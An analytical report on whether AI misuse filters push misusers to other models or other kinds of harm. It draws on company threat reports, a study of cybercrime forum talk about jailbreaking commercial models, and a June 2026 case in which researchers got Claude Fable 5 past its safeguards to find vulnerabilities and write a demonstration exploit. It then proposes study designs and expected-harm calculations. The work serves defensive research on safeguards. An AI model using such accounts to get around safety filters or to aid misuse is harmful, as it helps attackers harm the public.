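Evidence from other companies is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. One was an influence operation called A2Z, which OpenAI stopped in 2024. The next year, Anthropic exposed an operation linked to the same actor. OpenAI calls this a striking example of hopping between models, but the actor may have used both companies' models from the start. The same may be true of a political campaign in Kenya, which Anthropic found on Claude after OpenAI passed on a tip about a repeat offender on its own platform.

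People who misuse AI often use several models for reasons unrelated to safeguards. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different stages of their work. A Chinese studio behind more than 20 deceptive dating apps used Claude to converse with victims, a smaller model to suggest replies to its paid workers, and an image model to make profile pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Cambodian romance scam that combined hand-typed ChatGPT requests with an automated chatbot. Counting everyone who uses two models as having switched would overstate how often misusers move from one model to another.

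Some misusers also stay with a guarded model when others are available. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write social media posts. Both had to hide their location to use it, and it refused one group's request for personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. OpenAI says China's strategy for such operations favours locally run Chinese models, and it doesn't know why these groups chose ChatGPT. Perhaps they found its English better or knew how to use it.

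None of these reports compares categories of misuse before and after a safeguard. Guru and colleagues come closest by comparing two halves of a year. From the first half to the second, use of Claude for phishing fell by 8.6%, while its use for finding accounts on a victim's network rose by 8.9%. But both uses are parts of hacking, and no new safeguard separates the two periods.

### What people on cybercrime forums want

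Discussions among cybercriminals give some idea of the demand for less restricted models. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) analysed 163 conversations from 21 forums between January and July 2025, with 1,661 contributors ranging from beginners to experts.

| Legal products (61 conversations) | Mentioned in | Criminal products (50 conversations) | Mentioned in |
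|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 32 | WormGPT | 13 |
| DeepSeek | 17 | FraudGPT | 9 |
| Claude | 12 | DarkGPT | 8 |
| Grok | 11 | ChaosGPT | 3 |

Contributors liked models they could run on their own computers, which had fewer restrictions and kept their requests private. They described DeepSeek as easier to manipulate and Claude as harder. Google's and Microsoft's products came up less often than in surveys of technology workers. This suggests that safeguards influence which model a criminal picks.

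Contributors also complained about the quality of the alternatives. One wrote that a model run at home would never give "even 1% of the speed, power and depth" of a commercial one. Many therefore stayed with commercial models and tried to jailbreak them. Jailbreaking accounted for 12.8% of the themes that Dupont and colleagues recorded, compared with 8.8% for how best to use commercial models in crime.

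An AI product sold to criminals may not be a different model. One contributor believed that GhostGPT, one such product, was a jailbroken version of ChatGPT accessed through a Telegram bot. Other products seemed unfinished, or vanished after a few months because nobody was interested.

The complaints about quality date from the first half of 2025. In more recent tests on simulated intelligence and weapons tasks, Anthropic found that open-weight models trailed the leading ones but were often still capable enough to cause concern. Misusers therefore probably give up less by switching to such a model now than the forum users thought.

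The forum study can't show whether people switch category. Dupont and colleagues didn't follow individuals over time, and they left out conversations about sexual imagery, a category a blocked user might turn to. Some contributors were probably undercover security analysts. Counts of mentions also partly reflect how well known a product is, which may be why ChatGPT is mentioned most despite its restrictions.

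### The Fable 5 episode in June 2026

What a filter on one model achieves depends on what else is available:

help removed = help from the filtered model − help from the best remaining option

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success alone, 30% with a developer's unfiltered model and 25% with another model. If the developer adds a filter that blocks the attacker, who then switches to the other model, the chance of success falls by 5 percentage points. A developer that looked only at its own model would estimate a fall of 20 points.

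One measurement of this kind comes from a dispute over Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version for selected partners with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government restricted foreigners' access to both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions.

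During the suspension, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company names eight: five of its own weaker models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For this one task, blocking Fable 5 made almost no difference to the help available, because an attacker could have used any of the other models.

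When the classifier Anthropic added as a fix blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, which is one of the eight. Anthropic's own system can therefore switch a misuser to another model, though this matters little if the demonstration was routine defensive work, as Anthropic maintains.

Anthropic had a strong interest in the result, because its best models were off the market and the test supported its argument that the bypass had exposed nothing uniquely dangerous. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extremely strong. But Anthropic doesn't mention anyone outside the company repeating the comparison with other models.

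The test covered one exploit for one vulnerability, so it's a poor guide to harder attacks. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, and Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards. There may be no good substitute for it in the hardest attacks, in which case a filter would deprive attackers of a lot of help. The test also shows only that other models could have replaced Fable 5 for this task, not that any attacker switched.

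The suspension probably provides little of that evidence, even though every user lost Fable 5 on the same day. The model had been available for only three days, so few misusers could have come to rely on it. The suspension also blocked every use of the model, unlike a filter on one category.

Anthropic now proposes to rate jailbreaks partly by how much they add to what an attacker can already do with existing tools, including weaker AI models. This makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but as a general rule, it could let each developer excuse a weakness because its competitors have the same one. All eight models could then keep producing the exploit while each developer rated its own contribution as negligible.

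### Why company data can mislead

Companies find misuse most easily where they have safeguards, because a classifier that blocks a request also alerts investigators. Conventional weapons are a new category in Anthropic's 2026 report, and the company recently introduced classifiers for weapons development and powerful explosives. If its next report contains more weapons cases, better detection will probably be part of the reason.

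Guru and colleagues face this problem too. The share of accounts they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of their study, and they acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed. Improved detection alone could explain the whole increase if Anthropic became about two and a half times better at catching riskier accounts and no better at catching the rest. They also chose the 832 accounts because they had enough detail about them, which favours the kinds of misuse that Anthropic observes best.

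The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters didn't run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had this access. They could have made a useful comparison group for a study of the filters, but the setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging.

Developers see even less of what happens on other models. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, but the finished platform ran on local models. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped the design work but not the surveillance. People who switch models may also not know which one they are using. Over ten days, Moonshot, which makes Kimi, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude, so someone who had left Claude for Kimi might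 have been using Claude again.

These problems can combine. In a hypothetical case, a company introduces a weapons filter and hires more fraud investigators at the same time. It detects 90% of weapons requests on its own model before and after these changes, but the share of fraud it detects rises from 20% to 30%.

| Requests | Actual number before | Actual number after | Company's count before | Company's count after |
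|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, on the company's model | 100 | 30 | 90 | 27 |
| Weapons, on other models | 50 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Fraud, on the company's model | 300 | 300 | 60 | 90 |

All 70 of the weapons requests that disappeared from the company's model went to other models, and nobody turned to fraud. The displacement rate was therefore zero between categories and 1 between models. But the company counted 63 fewer weapons requests and 30 more fraud requests, which gave a displacement rate of 0.48 between categories. It would worry about fraud and miss that its filter hadn't reduced the total number of weapons requests.

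### A study that could measure both moves

Research on cybercrime offers a starting point. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, examined reports of malicious internet addresses and cryptocurrency scams for about a year on either side of ChatGPT's release. Their statistical model has this form:

reports = starting level + trend × time + jump × (0 before release, 1 after) + change in trend × time since release

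The jump measures an immediate effect, and the change in trend measures a gradual one. A researcher could use the launch date of a new classifier in place of ChatGPT's release. But a single date is weak evidence, because the estimate also includes the effects of anything else that happened around then.

Several developers could solve this by introducing the same classifier on different dates. A random split of accounts, modelled on the PrEP trials, works within one company, but staggering the dates across companies would also reveal movement between models. Romance scams would be a better subject than bioweapons, because no developer should delay a bioweapons filter it considers necessary. Delaying a romance scam filter by a few months would do less damage, and scammers have close substitutes, such as investment fraud, so any switching should be easier to detect.

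Suppose two models have equal traffic, and each filter cuts romance scams on its model by 40 per million conversations. The table gives invented figures for other kinds of fraud.

| Other fraud per million conversations | January–April | May–August | September–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (filter from May) | 100 | 130 | 150 |
| Model B (filter from September) | 100 | 120 | 150 |

When either A's or B's filter starts, other fraud rises by 30 on that model and by 20 on the other. Each filter therefore seems to add 10 cases of other fraud on its own model, for a displacement rate between categories of 10/40 = 0.25. For this to be a coincidence, something else would have to add those 10 cases on each model just as its filter started.

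The study should also count romance scams on B when A's filter starts. A sudden rise of 20 per million would put the displacement rate between models at 20/40 = 0.5. Some people blocked on A might commit other fraud on B, which would raise B's figures and hide part of the switch between categories. Reports from victims would help because they include fraud committed with any model.

Detection has to stay the same throughout. Researchers could draw a random sample of conversations from each model and check every conversation in it for every kind of misuse, whether or not a filter had flagged anything. They would need about 3,200 cases per model in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in a comparison of two models. At 100 cases per million conversations, they would have to check 32 million conversations per model in each period. An AI system could do this, though users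 might reasonably object.

Red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses, would show whether protection had changed. The experts should spend the same number of hours on every category before and after the filter is added, which would supply the figures missing from the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of jailbreak times. They should also attack the old version again at the end, in case they have become better at attacking. For example, getting help with investment fraud might take ten hours at the start and five at the end. If the old version now takes five hours too, the attackers have improved, but if it still takes ten, the new version's protection is weaker.

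| What the study finds | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Blocked users commit more of other kinds of fraud, and attack times stay the same | they switched category |
| Other fraud rises among all users, and attack times fall | protection against it weakened |
| Romance scams rise on other models when the filter starts | blocked users switched model |
| The company reports more fraud, but the random sample doesn't contain more | detection improved |

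Company figures would still not cover models that people run on their own computers. Forum discussions and computers seized by police could give a rough idea of how many misusers had moved to these models. Competing companies may also be reluctant to share their figures, although Anthropic and OpenAI already exchange information about individual cases.

### When full displacement is still a gain

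A count of how many people switch doesn't show whether a filter did any good. The break-even rate for narrow filters compares the severity of one attack with that of one fraud. Most attempts at a biological attack would fail, however, so the comparison should use

expected harm = chance of success × damage if it succeeds

Suppose an attempted biological attack with a model's help has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and would do a million units of damage if it succeeded. Its expected harm is 100 units. If an attempted fraud has a 50% chance of doing 4 units of damage, its expected harm is 2 units.

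| What happens after the filter starts | Displacement rate, counting people | Harm prevented | Harm added | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten would-be attackers attempt one fraud each instead | 1 | 1,000 | 20 | gain of 980 |
| The same ten attempt 100 frauds each | 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | loss of 1,000 |
| Ten people with a 1 in 100 million chance of a successful attack attempt one fraud each | 1 | 0.1 | 20 | loss of 19.9 |
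| A fraud filter stops 1,000 attempts by 1,000 fraudsters, and ten of them attack hospitals instead (300 units each) | 0.01 | 2,000 | 3,000 | loss of 1,000 |
| Ten would-be attackers move to a model that gives them 40% of the original chance of success | 1 | 1,000 | 400 | gain of 600 |

In the first row, every blocked person turns to fraud, but the filter still prevents 98% of the expected harm. Each of them would have to attempt 50 frauds for the expected harm to be as high as it would be without the filter.

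The third row shows how much the result depends on the chance of success. At one fraud per person, a filter against biological attacks breaks even when that chance is 2 in a million, so the filter would do more harm than good only if the estimate of 1 in 10,000 were more than 50 times too high. Nobody knows the real chance to within a factor of 50, and it must vary enormously between a trained virologist and an angry teenager. But the possible loss in the third row is tiny compared with the possible gain in the first, so this uncertainty favours having the filter.

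The fourth row shows the opposite case, where a filter against a lesser harm pushes a few people towards a worse one. Only 1% of the fraudsters switch, but the filter still does more harm than good. Terrorism may be a real example, since Sandler suggests that protecting buildings led terrorists to commit fewer but deadlier attacks. Before adding a filter against a common harm, a developer should therefore ask what the most dangerous people it blocks would do next.

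When misusers switch models, the effect on harm depends on how good the substitute is and whether anyone is monitoring use. If the original developer's monitoring would have stopped half of the ten attackers anyway, the expected harm without the filter is 500 units. If the filter drives all ten to an unmonitored model that gives them 60% of their original chance of success, the expected harm rises to 600. But a block can also help monitoring. Anthropic discovered the platform for life scientists because its classifier had stopped a request for help with a grant application.
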